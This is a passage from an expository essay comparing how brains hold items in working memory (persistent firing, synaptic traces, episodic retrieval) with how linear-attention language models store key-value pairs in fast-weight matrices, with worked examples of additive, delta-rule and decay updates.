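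Both experiments show that the brain's response depended on an item that could no longer be detected in the recordings, but they do not show that synapses held it. The neurons for a waiting item may have kept firing slightly faster than usual, a difference too small for scalp electrodes to detect. A flash could push those neurons further than the others and make the difference detectable. Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020), in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory and their corresponding neural states*, accept this limit, although Stokes helped to develop the flash method. They consider pinging a more sensitive way to detect a memory, but not a way to identify its mechanism.

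There is some evidence that the original recordings did contain a signal. A later re-analysis of the Wolff data used the power of alpha oscillations (rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second) instead of voltage, and decoded the unattended items during the delay, though not consistently throughout.

Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, describe that re-analysis and test what the alpha signal does. Twenty-eight people completed 1,728 trials each, with delays of one or three seconds. Facilitation should have weakened considerably by three seconds, so a memory that depends on it might need refreshing. If alpha activity did the refreshing, it should have carried both items, but it carried only the item for the first test, and the other became undetectable. This makes alpha activity less likely to be the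 general store, but the data cannot exclude steady firing that EEG misses.

Weng and colleagues reported that, with their flashes, readout of the second item increased only when that item became the next to be tested. A trace that just fades should be harder to read later. The increase suggests that people had by then brought the item back into attention, so the second flash may have revealed a refreshed memory rather than a silent one.

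### Neurons that keep firing

A scalp electrode adds up the activity of a very large number of neurons, and an fMRI voxel does much the same. So researchers have to record inside the brain to see whether individual neurons keep firing for an item waiting in memory. They can do this in people when doctors have implanted electrodes to locate the source of epileptic seizures.

*Persistently active neurons in human medial frontal and medial temporal lobe support working memory* (2017) had already reported, from such recordings, neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala that kept firing for particular images while people held up to three in memory. Both regions are in the medial temporal lobe, which is essential for forming lasting memories. But the finding did not show what happens to an item that a person has set aside.

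Paluch, Magnuski and colleagues (2025), in *Unattended working memory items are coded by persistent activity*, recorded neurons in 12 people who held two familiar images in working memory and shifted their attention between them. Neurons selective for the unattended image kept firing. The cue to shift attention did change the pattern of activity across the neurons, so the information had changed form. Paluch and colleagues conclude that unattended items are not silent.

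However, they could decode the unattended image on single trials only when they used cells already known to be selective for the images. The decoder failed when they used every cell they had recorded in the medial temporal lobe. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* (2024) describes this kind of selection in a similar task. Patients first view many images while researchers look for neurons that respond strongly to one of them, and the memory task then uses the images that triggered those responses.

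Adding uninformative cells makes a decoder less accurate because it must learn which cells are informative from a limited number of trials. Suppose that four cells each shift their firing by one standard deviation when a certain image is in memory, and that a simple decoder weights each cell by the difference in its average firing between 20 trials with the image and 20 without. With only those four cells, the decoder would be right about 83 per cent of the time. If 196 uninformative cells are added, each gets a small accidental weight, and accuracy falls to about 66 per cent. With 996 uninformative cells, it falls to about 58 per cent, which is hard to tell from chance in a short experiment.

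The selection is legitimate if it uses a separate task, as it does in the dataset, but it tilts the study towards images that have dedicated neurons. A familiar face may have such neurons, but a striped patch at 37 degrees probably doesn't. Paluch and colleagues also recorded from a different part of the brain than the one that contributes most to the signal Wolff and colleagues measured at the back of the scalp, so an item could be active in the medial temporal lobe and silent in visual cortex. According to Science in Poland's report on the study, *Sustained neural activity is needed to keep thoughts in working memory*, methods that monitor large groups of neurons may miss activity in individual cells. That is a good reason to doubt the older evidence for silence, but it doesn't rule out a synaptic trace alongside the firing.

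Single-neuron recordings also provide evidence for the other side. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts* (2021) found that neurons tied to a particular concept could become active again after falling silent. The task required frequent shifts of attention and holding a fairly large amount in memory, which may explain some of the difference in results.

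Recordings alone cannot show that persistent firing is necessary for working memory. *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity in human working memory* combined recordings with stimulation in 30 patients. On some trials, the researchers stimulated the hippocampus for two seconds of the delay, using a one-milliampere current at 50 pulses per second. Patients then answered more slowly and less accurately. The stimulation also reduced item-specific firing in the hippocampus and in the ventral temporal cortex, a part of the visual system that helps recognise objects. Performance tended to be worse on trials with more neural disruption.

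This is good evidence that the hippocampus contributes to such memories, but weaker evidence that the firing itself stores them. A hundred pulses would make many neurons release transmitter, which changes the state of their synapses as well as their firing. If the memory was stored in the synapses, the stimulation could have damaged it there and so reduced the item-specific firing.

### Firing that comes and goes

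In monkeys, researchers can record from hundreds of neurons at once, so they don't need to average over trials, which can be misleading. Suppose neurons represent an item perfectly half the time and not at all the other half, with the timing varying from trial to trial. A decoder choosing between two items would be right on three quarters of the trials at every point in the delay, and its average accuracy would look steady.

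*Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024) reports something like this in the prefrontal cortex. Three monkeys saw a spot flash at one of eight locations, waited about one and a half seconds, and looked towards that location. Electrodes with 384 recording channels picked up an average of 329 units per session (a unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrode cannot separate). On average across trials, a decoder could distinguish the remembered location from the opposite one throughout the delay, but on single trials its confidence repeatedly dropped to chance and recovered.

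The researchers called the two conditions On and Off states. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average and Off states 146. To check that the states were not a product of the decoder, the researchers used half of the neurons to identify the states and then examined the other half. The remembered location explained 8.2 per cent of the variance in those neurons' firing rates in On states, but only 0.7 per cent in Off states. The average firing rate in Off states was indistinguishable from its level before the cue. A decoder trained only on Off states did not work reliably either, which is evidence against a second code that the original decoder had missed.

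But the item left a trace in when the neurons fired relative to one another. For each pair of neurons, Panichello and colleagues counted how often one fired within ten milliseconds of the other, after correcting for their firing rates. About 1.4 per cent of pairs showed a reliable relationship, called a functional connection. Different pairs were connected depending on the remembered location, even in Off states, when firing rates no longer indicated the location. Neurons that had both responded to a cue were connected during the delay 2.5 times as often as expected by chance. This is what one would expect if the cue had temporarily strengthened synapses among the neurons that responded to it.

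The connections are still inferred from spikes. Units with a baseline of about 5.8 spikes per second together produce some 190 spikes in 100 milliseconds, even with no item in memory. Those spikes pass through the synapses and can reveal their strengths, somewhat as a ping would. But shared input from elsewhere could also make two neurons fire together. The dependence on location was significant in Off states but not in On states, which is puzzling because synapses strengthened by the cue should still be stronger when the neurons become active. Off states are also short, and many theories of persistent activity could be compatible with a local gap of 150 milliseconds, especially if neurons elsewhere kept firing.

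*Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) looked for the gaps in the firing itself. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues recorded 2,297 single neurons and 837 further units from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys in a similar task. In one example trial, the combined firing of 253 units was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond intervals, although hardly any single neuron fired throughout. The remembered location was the one this recording site responded to most strongly. For a location that drew a weaker response, only one interval passed the same threshold. A researcher who chose that location could have concluded there was no persistent activity.

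They then pooled the spikes of neurons that preferred the same location and measured the longest gap between them. If neurons fell silent together, the real recordings should contain longer gaps than artificial recordings built by mixing neurons from different trials, particularly in groups that fire a lot. The method detected silences of 100 milliseconds in simulated data but found none in the monkeys. The monkeys' spikes were spread more evenly than those in the mixed recordings, as if the neurons took turns firing during the delay.

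Yet the information did fluctuate. Mozumder and colleagues used a decoder to define on and off states, and found that neurons lost about three quarters of their tuning to the location in off states. The fluctuations were weakly shared between the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain. Parietal tuning fell by 30 per cent during prefrontal off states, and prefrontal tuning fell by 12 per cent during parietal off states. So other regions only partly compensate when tuning drops in one.

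The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found moments when firing rates carry little information about the remembered item, and neither found that the neurons stopped firing completely. They differ on whether the neurons' extra firing also stops at those moments. Mozumder and colleagues allow that synapses may hold the memory during the off states, but they consider this less effective than persistent firing because off states were associated with more errors.

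### A waiting item need not be a silent one

Stokes and colleagues argue that whether a remembered item is guiding behavior is a separate question from how neurons store it. Much of the debate assumes that attended items are active and unattended ones silent, which they say confuses the two questions. In their example, a speaker who gets a two-part question after a talk must remember the second part while answering the first, without letting the second interfere. They call the first part functionally active because it guides what the speaker is doing now, and the second functionally latent because it does not.

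The second part could be in another brain area, or in the same neurons but in a different pattern, or in the same pattern at lower strength. It could also be in a reversed pattern, with neurons that favour the item firing less than usual. The memory isn't silent in any of these cases, but a decoder trained on attended items would score at chance if the patterns are unrelated, somewhat above chance if the pattern is merely weaker, and below chance if it is reversed. Stokes and colleagues cite two fMRI studies that found below-chance scores for waiting items. The change of pattern that Paluch and colleagues saw after the cue fits with the same neurons using a different code.

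Conversely, an attended item could be stored silently, because strengthened synapses can turn the next input directly into the right response. In an EEG study by the same group, both the active and the latent item could be decoded, but only the active item's decoding strength predicted how quickly people responded on that trial. Stokes and colleagues therefore recommend focusing less on whether an item can be decoded and more on what the neural state does. A decodable signal might reflect mental imagery or anticipation of the test rather than the memory itself.

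### An ordinary memory of a few seconds ago

Beukers, Buschman and colleagues (2021), in *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?*, accept that items can be silent but doubt that this requires a special short-term mechanism. Episodic memory can already form a lasting memory after a single exposure by quickly changing synapses, especially in the hippocampus. When a person stops attending to an item, its active representation could end, and the person would later retrieve the item from episodic memory, as they would recall what they had for breakfast.

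On this account, the waiting item vanishes from the recordings because it is in long-term storage. The magnetic pulse (TMS) and the flash bring it back by indirectly stimulating the hippocampus, which triggers retrieval. Beukers and colleagues note that TMS can activate the network linking cortex and hippocampus, and that activity from a flash travels up the visual system to the hippocampus. They also cite patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe who do badly on visual memory tasks after delays of four seconds, and in one study after only one second. The harm from hippocampal stimulation would also fit this account, since the current could interfere with retrieval. *Ramping-up hippocampal ripples and their neocortical coupling support human visual short-term memory* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also links the hippocampus to memory over short delays.

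These experiments repeat a small set of stimuli over hundreds of trials. The standard objection is that if every trial left a lasting trace, the traces would accumulate and people would confuse the present trial with earlier ones. Beukers and colleagues reply that episodic memories include their context. The brain could keep active one simple signal that marks the current trial, another for an item's position, and a third that drifts slowly with time. A memory comes back when its context resembles the present one, so older memories stay in storage but are harder to reach.

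They also use this to explain the two flashes in Wolff and colleagues' experiment. At the first flash, the drifting signal still resembles its state when the items appeared, so both items come back. By the second flash it has drifted too far, and only the item whose position the person now has in mind gets enough support to come back. On this account, an item that people are allowed to forget is still stored, but the change of context keeps it from being retrieved.

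The account relies on a form of memory that everyone accepts, but its contexts are easy to adjust after the fact. Beukers and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of context signals could produce the same results. They suggest recording from the hippocampus during a flash and testing patients with hippocampal damage on the two-cue task. A patient's failure would support the account, but success would not refute it, because they define episodic memory by how long its traces last, not where they are. The two theories therefore differ most clearly on whether an unrefreshed trace disappears within seconds or lasts for minutes.

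### Four readings of a failed decode

A decoder may fail to find an item because the item is gone, or because the researcher is measuring the wrong signal or the wrong cells, or measuring at the wrong time, and each problem needs a different fix.

| Reading | How it could happen | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No information | The person has let the item go | The person cannot report it when unexpectedly asked |
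| Wrong signal | The item is in synapses, in the relative timing of spikes, or in firing that scalp voltage does not reflect | A different measurement on the same trials recovers it |
| Wrong cells | A few neurons carry it among many that don't, or it is in another region | Cells selected in a separate task recover it |
| Wrong moment | Firing for the item comes in bursts, at different times on each trial | Single-trial decoding finds the bursts |

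In the two-cue task, people go on to answer correctly about the uncued item, which rules out the first reading. The other three can all be true of the same trial. Paluch and colleagues measured a different signal from different cells than the EEG studies did, so we can't tell from their result which difference mattered.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record EEG and single neurons on the same trials. Patients with implanted electrodes would do the two-cue task with images for which screening had found selective neurons, and researchers would flash a ping on half the trials. If the waiting image can no longer be decoded from EEG while the selected neurons keep firing for it, earlier studies missed the activity because of the signal they measured and the cells they sampled. If the neurons fire for it in scattered bursts, earlier studies missed it because of its timing.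 If the neurons return to baseline until the ping, and the ping then revives the image, silent storage becomes much more plausible, though unrecorded neurons could still be holding it.

To exclude those, researchers would have to stop the firing and see whether the memory survives. In an animal, they could use light-sensitive proteins to silence the neurons for a chosen part of the delay, then let them recover before the test. If persistent activity holds the item, it should be lost as soon as the gap is too long for the network to bridge. If facilitation holds it, the memory should fade gradually, with little left after five seconds at the values used earlier, though slower augmentation would stretch that decline over tens of seconds. An episodic trace should survive a gap of minutes if the animal returns to the same context.

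The silencing is difficult because it must reach every region that carries the item. If a group of neurons stays active, it could restore the item afterwards and make an active memory look silent.

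## Fast weights and their equivalence to linear attention

Researchers can read every number in a language model's recurrent state, whereas neuroscientists usually have to infer the state of a synapse from spikes. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers do. In many current models, the state is a matrix of fast weights. The model updates this matrix as it processes text and multiplies each query by it, as it would with a trained weight matrix. *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 among the large models with such layers.

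### From changeable synapses to linear attention

In their 1943 founding paper on artificial neural networks, McCulloch and Pitts considered "alterable synapses" and proposed replacing them with loops of activity, as Irie and Gershman recount. Von der Malsburg (1981) proposed networks in which a fast-changing weight multiplies each slow one. The strength of the facilitating synapse has the same form, a fixed $J$ times a changing $u \cdot x$. Hinton and Plaut (1987) instead added the fast weight to the slow one, much as Clark and Abbott later added $A_{ij}$ to $J_{ij}$. But Hinton and Plaut trained both sets of weights with the same gradient descent, and the two sets differed only in learning rate.

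In 1991 and 1992 Schmidhuber had one network learn to change the weights of another. A slow network reads the input and computes changes to the fast network's weights, and gradient descent trains only the slow one. The pair is now called a fast weight programmer. One motive was to have more values that change during reading for each trained weight. A conventional recurrent network with 1,000 units has about a million trained weights but only 1,000 values that change as it reads, whereas a fast weight matrix lets far more change.

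A network that had to output each of those weight changes separately would be enormous. Schmidhuber instead used the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another to produce a matrix, so two vectors of 128 numbers specify 16,384 weight changes. Earlier outer-product memories, described by Steinbuch in 1961 and Kohonen in 1972, associated patterns that someone had supplied, whereas a fast weight programmer learns which vectors to associate.

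*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues (2016) with showing that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast weight designs of the 1990s. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from transformers and reached the recurrent form while trying to make them more efficient on long sequences. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, then explained the connection and used it to work out when such models run short of memory capacity. Schmidhuber was partly writing about his own earlier work, but readers can check the equivalence in a few lines of algebra.

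### Turning the cache into a matrix

As in the nurse example, an attention layer computes $y_t = V_t\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t^{\top} q_t)$. Without the softmax, only matrix products remain, and the brackets can move:

$$y_t = V_t\,(K_t^{\top} q_t) = (V_t K_t^{\top})\,q_t$$

The first version compares the query with every stored key and then mixes the values. The second multiplies the values and keys together before any query arrives. Their product is a sum with one term for each token,

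$$S_t = V_t K_t^{\top} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} v_\tau k_\tau^{\top}$$

and separating the newest term from the rest gives a recurrence:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\,q_t$$

The layer no longer needs the cache. It writes a token by adding the outer product of its value and key to $S$, and it reads by multiplying $S$ with a query. If keys and values have 128 entries each, $S$ has 16,384 numbers however long the text is, while one head's cache is larger than that after 64 tokens.

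The two versions give the same output for every query but store different things. Anyone who inspects $K$ and $V$ can still find the key and value of "Marta" in column 7, whereas $S$ contains only the sum over all tokens. A layer without softmax uses only that sum, so any other information in its cache goes unused. Irie and Gershman likewise conclude that, without softmax, even an endlessly growing cache is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

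The softmax exponentiates each score and then divides by the total. The exponential prevents the regrouping, so Katharopoulos and colleagues replace $\exp(k^{\top} q)$ with $\phi(k)^{\top}\phi(q)$, where $\phi$ maps a vector to one with positive entries. Any similarity score of this form can be regrouped. The exponential can also be written this way, but only if $\phi$ produces infinitely many entries, because $e^x = 1 + x + x^2/2 + \dots$ and each higher power of $k^{\top} q$ requires products of more entries of $k$. An exact softmax memory would therefore need an infinitely wide matrix, so the softmax layer keeps the individual keys instead.

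Dividing by the total causes no such trouble. The layer keeps a second running sum, the normaliser, and divides by it when it reads:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad y_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t^{\top}\phi(q_t)}$$

Here $S$ accumulates $v\,\phi(k)^{\top}$. Schlag and colleagues found that $z$ grows without limit on long texts and that their model trained better without it, so they rescaled each key and query instead. Recent models usually scale keys and queries to length one and omit $z$.

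### Two pairs in three memories

We can compare these choices on a small example in which the key (1, 0) is paired with the value 3 and the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 5. Both keys have length one, and their overlap, $k_1^{\top}k_2$, is 0.6. The values are single numbers, so $S$ is a row of two numbers.

The additive rule gives

$$S = 3\,(1,\,0) + 5\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (6,\,4)$$

Reading with the first key returns 6 instead of 3, because the second pair adds 5 × 0.6 = 3. Reading with the second key returns 6.8 instead of 5.

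The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960 and which amounts to a gradient step on the recall error, first checks what the memory already returns. After the first pair, $S$ is (3, 0), and the second key reads 1.8 from it. The value should be 5, so the rule adds only the missing 3.2:

$$S = (3,\,0) + 3.2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (4.92,\,2.56)$$

The second key now returns exactly 5. The first returns 4.92 because the correction for the second pair also changed the first key's output.

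Softmax attention keeps both pairs in its cache. The query (10, 0) points in the same direction as the first key but is ten times as long. It scores 10 against the first key and 6 against the second. After the softmax, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the output is about 3.04.

| Memory | What it stores | First key (correct: 3) | Second key (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
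| Additive with normaliser | (6, 4) and $z$ = (1.6, 0.8) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Delta rule | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| Softmax, queries ten times as long | both keys and both values | 3.04 | 4.96 |

The normaliser turns the sum into an average, so the answers fall between 3 and 5, but it cannot separate the two pairs any better. A longer query doesn't help either. The query (10, 0) makes the additive memory return 60 and leaves the normalised one at 3.75. With softmax, a longer query separates the keys more sharply. The query (1, 0) returns 3.80, and (10, 0) returns 3.04.

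Softmax attention can also suffer from crowding. Each additional key with an overlap of 0.6 would receive about a fiftieth of the right key's weight, so about 55 of them would together outweigh it. A longer query vector would fix this too, and training can produce one.

### Interference and the limit on exact recall

The leak in the additive memory follows a general formula. If all keys have length one, reading with the key of pair $j$ returns

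$$S\,k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i^{\top} k_j)\,v_i$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Each other value contributes in proportion to the overlap between its key and $k_j$, so the sum is zero for every set of values only if the other keys are orthogonal to $k_j$. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), key overlap alone also controls interference under the delta rule.

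For the two pairs above, the row (3, 4) is a better matrix because it returns exactly 3 for the first key and exactly 5 for the second. The delta rule would approach this row if the text repeated the pairs, since each further pass would cut the error on the first key to 36 per cent of its previous value. A model that reads a text once doesn't get these extra passes. The wrong answer of 4.92 therefore comes from how the memory was written, since a row of two numbers can store both pairs.

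A third pair would reach that second limit. To return the right values for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the matrix must be (3, 4), so it returns 4 for the key (0, 1), whatever value the text gave that key. In two dimensions, any third key is a weighted sum of two others that point in different directions, and a matrix always returns the same weighted sum of their values. With keys of dimension $d_k$, a matrix can therefore store at most $d_k$ pairs with arbitrary values and return each exactly.

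Oh and colleagues use this to construct a case that no update rule for a single matrix can solve. Three keys of length one satisfy $k_1 = k_2 + k_3$, with $k_1$ paired with "No" and the other two with "Yes". If the readings for $k_2$ and $k_3$ both favour "Yes", so does their sum, which is the reading for $k_1$, and that answer is wrong. Plain linear attention gets two of the three answers wrong. Adding decay, the delta rule or both can reduce the errors to one but not to zero. Their model keeps a second matrix, a slowly changing average of past states, and chooses between the two matrices for each query. With suitable settings, this recovers all three answers.

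Schlag and colleagues tested the limit with 64-dimensional keys. They trained small models to store a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one of the keys. The additive memory began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When they used versions of $\phi$ that expand the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began at around that many pairs. Softmax attention did better than all of them, though it was hard to train to full convergence with more than 500 keys.

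### Recall when a close answer is good enough

These tests score how closely the output matches the stored vector, but a language model can often predict the right token without a close match. To continue with "Marta", the right name only has to score higher than the alternatives. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) stresses that the capacity of such a matrix depends strongly on the criterion used.

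A rough calculation shows how much the two criteria differ. Suppose an additive matrix stores 1,000 pairs of random 128-dimensional unit vectors. The overlap between two random keys is typically about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. The 999 unwanted contributions add up to a vector about 2.8 times as long as the right value, so the output looks like noise. But this vector points in no particular direction, and its component along any one wrong value is typically only about 0.26. If each value is scored by its dot product with the output, the right value scores about 1 and the best wrong one about 0.85. A layer that picks the highest score would be right roughly seven times in ten, even though the matrix holds about eight times as many pairs as exact recall allows.

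The limit is higher still with the best possible matrix. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp threshold for random vectors when there are as many possible answers as stored pairs. The number of pairs $p$ can grow until $p \log p = d^2/2$. For 128 dimensions, this is about 1,160 pairs, although the formula is exact only for very large $d$. The matrix is also optimised using all the pairs at once, which a model reading one token at a time cannot do.

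Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how much trained layers can recall in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. Their models read random pairs of key and value tokens and had to supply the value when a key came up again. With recurrent states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, the models recalled roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or about 8, 32 and 128 pairs. Changing the number of parameters or the arrangement of heads had much less effect than changing the state size. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew, which one would expect from growing interference.

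This seems to conflict with *Direct access attention* (2026), which puts capacity on the order of the number of heads times the key dimension. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's models, that product grew fourfold from the smallest state to the largest, while recall grew sixteenfold, in proportion to the whole state. The criterion probably explains the difference again, since they counted a value as recalled if the model chose the right token. The key dimension limits exact recall, but it doesn't reliably predict how many names a layer can pick out correctly.

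Each value in the test was one of 4,096 tokens, which takes 12 bits to specify. At one value for every 32 numbers, the matrix stores less than 0.4 bits of recallable information per number, even though computers typically use 16 or 32 bits for each.

At the size used in a real language model, a single layer can still recall thousands of pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of their 340-million-parameter models could recall about 3,600, and then trained single layers on the recall task. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, the layer with the delta rule recalled 3,442 and the additive layer recalled 3,018.

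Ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused. When the second word of a rare two-word sequence recurs in a text, a model can predict it by recalling the first occurrence. On such words, the fixed-state models had a prediction loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the softmax model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On all other words, the difference was at most 0.04. When the first occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, the gap for DeltaNet, the model built on the delta rule, was 0.46. Only 1.7 per cent of tokens call for this kind of recall, so ordinary training does little to teach it. For the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. Together, these changes closed the long-distance gap to a softmax model with standard training, but made general prediction slightly worse. So when a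 recurrent model forgets a name, it may be because the model never learned to store or retrieve it, and not because its state was full.

### What each update rule forgets

An additive memory cannot remove anything. Suppose the nurse in a text is Marta until Peter takes over, and the layer uses the same key both times. The matrix then returns the sum of the values for both names. The delta rule removes Marta's value as it writes Peter's. In a second test by Schlag and colleagues, keys kept receiving new values and the model had to return the latest value for a key. Their version of the delta rule learned the task, but the additive rule failed.

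The other common remedy is decay, which shrinks the old state before each write. The main update rules differ in how they combine the two:

| Model | Update | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$ | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$ | Everything in a head, at one rate |
| Gated Linear Attention | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$ | Everything, but each key coordinate at its own rate |
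| DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$ | What the current key returns |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$ | Everything at one rate, and also what the current key returns |

The model computes $\alpha_t$, $a_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token. $\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)$ is a matrix with the entries of $a_t$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. DeltaNet follows the rule of the worked example when $\beta_t = 1$ and leaves its state unchanged when $\beta_t = 0$.

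Mamba-2 belongs in the table because its recurrence has the same structure with different names. In the earlier notation for Mamba, $B_t$ acts as the key, the input as the value and $C_t$ as the query.

Decay reduces the interference from old pairs when reading new ones, but not the reverse, and it weakens the old pairs. In the worked example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 at the second write, the additive matrix becomes (4.5, 4). The error on the second key falls from 1.8 to 0.9 because the first pair is half as strong. But reading the first key still includes the full interference of 3 from the second pair, while the first key's own value has shrunk from 3 to 1.5.

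Schlag and colleagues compared the rules on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A small transformer scored 34.1, while the same model scored 38.3 with additive linear attention and 35.5 with the delta rule. The gap between the two rules was much wider when a larger version carried its state from one stretch of text to the next without a reset. That version scored 29.4 with the delta rule and above 260 with the additive rule.

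Besides storing and erasing content, a delta update can flip its sign. The update multiplies whatever the matrix holds along the current key by $1 - \beta_t$, which is −1 when $\beta_t = 2$, a value some versions allow. A head could therefore track whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s by flipping the sign at each 1. Its state would then contain the running result, from which nobody could recover the individual digits. Irie and Gershman note that models with only decay fail at this task, while DeltaNet can learn it.

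Mamba-3 achieves something similar by rotating its state as well as shrinking it. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) report that it reaches a scaled accuracy of 100 per cent on the odd-or-even task, against 4 per cent for Mamba-2. When they removed the rotation from trained models, new input lined up more closely with the old state and the state grew larger. They suggest that rotation keeps old and new content from accumulating in the same direction. Rotation also changes the direction of the information stored from a token as the text goes on.

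### Erasing in one place and writing in another

In DeltaNet, a single key determines both what to erase and where to write, and a single number $\beta_t$ sets the strength of both operations. Several models from 2026 make erasing and writing less dependent on each other.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) replaces $\beta_t$ with two vectors. One sets how strongly each coordinate of the key contributes to erasing, and the other sets how much of each coordinate of the new value the layer writes. The model can therefore erase an old association fully while writing only part of a new one. At 1.3 billion parameters, it had the best overall results among the recurrent models compared, with the clearest advantage in finding one of several competing items in a long text. What the layer erases still depends on the current key.

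Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, give the layer a separate address $e_t$ for erasing:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,D_t\,(I - \gamma_t e_t e_t^{\top})(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

From left to right, the update decays the old state ($D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decay rates), then removes a fraction $\gamma_t$ of what the memory returns for $e_t$, and finally applies the usual delta rule at $k_t$. After training, the erase address overlapped little with the write key. The average size of the overlap was 0.105, compared with about 0.07 for two random directions in the same space. The layer relied on separate erasing mostly in heads with little decay, where old content would otherwise have stayed.

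In hybrid models that also contain ordinary attention layers, this rule's more selective deletion slightly raised average benchmark scores. But when Li and colleagues tried to read older values back with their original keys, the version without separate erasing did better, so the higher scores don't indicate a more complete memory of the text.

*The Query Knows What to Forget* (Gupta, Das and Gupta, 2026) adds a second erase direction, taken from the current query, to the delta update. The second direction is needed because the query determines which interference the layer picks up, but a delta update at key $k_t$ changes what a query returns only in proportion to the query's overlap with $k_t$, and so cannot affect a query orthogonal to $k_t$. The models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested on finding an item in longer ones. At 8,000 tokens, the second direction raised accuracy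 from 64 to 92 per cent in one training run and from 51 to 84 per cent in another.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from the mechanism Gupta and colleagues describe. In the second run, a control that used a fixed random direction instead of the query reached 82 per cent at the same length. They also varied the strength of the correction in the finished models. Accuracy rose steadily with strength in one model but hardly changed in the other, even when they reversed the correction. This suggests that the other model gained from training with the rule and not from applying it.

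Under any of these rules, a layer can actually lose information. Once the text has introduced Peter, a delta layer may have removed "Marta" from its matrix, because training rewards deleting outdated content.

### How far the comparison with synapses goes

Irie and Gershman propose a way neurons could implement these equations, though they call the proposal "necessarily speculative". In their proposal, $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the synapse from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and the firing of the sending neurons serves as both key and query. Each receiving neuron fires at a rate of $\sum_i S_{ji} q_i$, the same multiplication that reads the matrix. Each synapse changes in proportion to $v_j k_i$, as in the outer-product update, where $v_j$ is the calcium that has built up in the receiving neuron.

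They also suggest that the matrix corresponds to AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast signal between excitatory neurons, and that NMDA receptors, which let in calcium, determine $v_j$. This has some support, since calcium triggers changes to AMPA receptors that can begin within seconds, whereas NMDA receptors usually change more slowly.

The refined update rules have looser biological counterparts. In DeltaNet, the change to the memory depends on the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns. A neuron could do something similar if its recent activity set a calcium threshold, with synapses strengthening above it and weakening below it. Models of synaptic plasticity have long included such thresholds. Decay corresponds to the gradual loss of synaptic changes as molecules are replaced or drift away.

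The proposal uses the same firing pattern as both key and query, which removes much of what makes attention flexible. A language model computes keys and queries with different slow weights, so the words "The nurse's name is" can produce a query that matches the key stored at "Marta". With a shared pattern, a cue instead retrieves what was stored under a pattern similar to its own. The value isn't independent either, because it is a weighted sum of the same incoming activity. Irie and Gershman acknowledge that real calcium does not respond so linearly.

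The receptors match less closely than the equations do. An entry of $S$ can be negative and can change sign from one token to the next, but a synapse cannot have a negative number of receptors. Changes that take seconds are also slow for speech, since several words are spoken in that time. Irie and Gershman liken Gated Linear Attention to a separate decay rate for each receiving neuron, but in the update rule above, the rates belong to the coordinates of the key, which are the sending neurons in their scheme.

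Irie and Gershman acknowledge that the equations omit two properties of real synapses. Synapses are noisy, and they change only if the relevant events occur within a certain time of each other.

Short-term facilitation only rescales whole columns of a fixed weight matrix, so it cannot store new pairs as an outer-product memory does. Clark and Abbott's Hebbian rule is closer to $S$, but the two factors in their rule are the activities of the connected neurons, a constraint that does not apply to a language model's keys and values.

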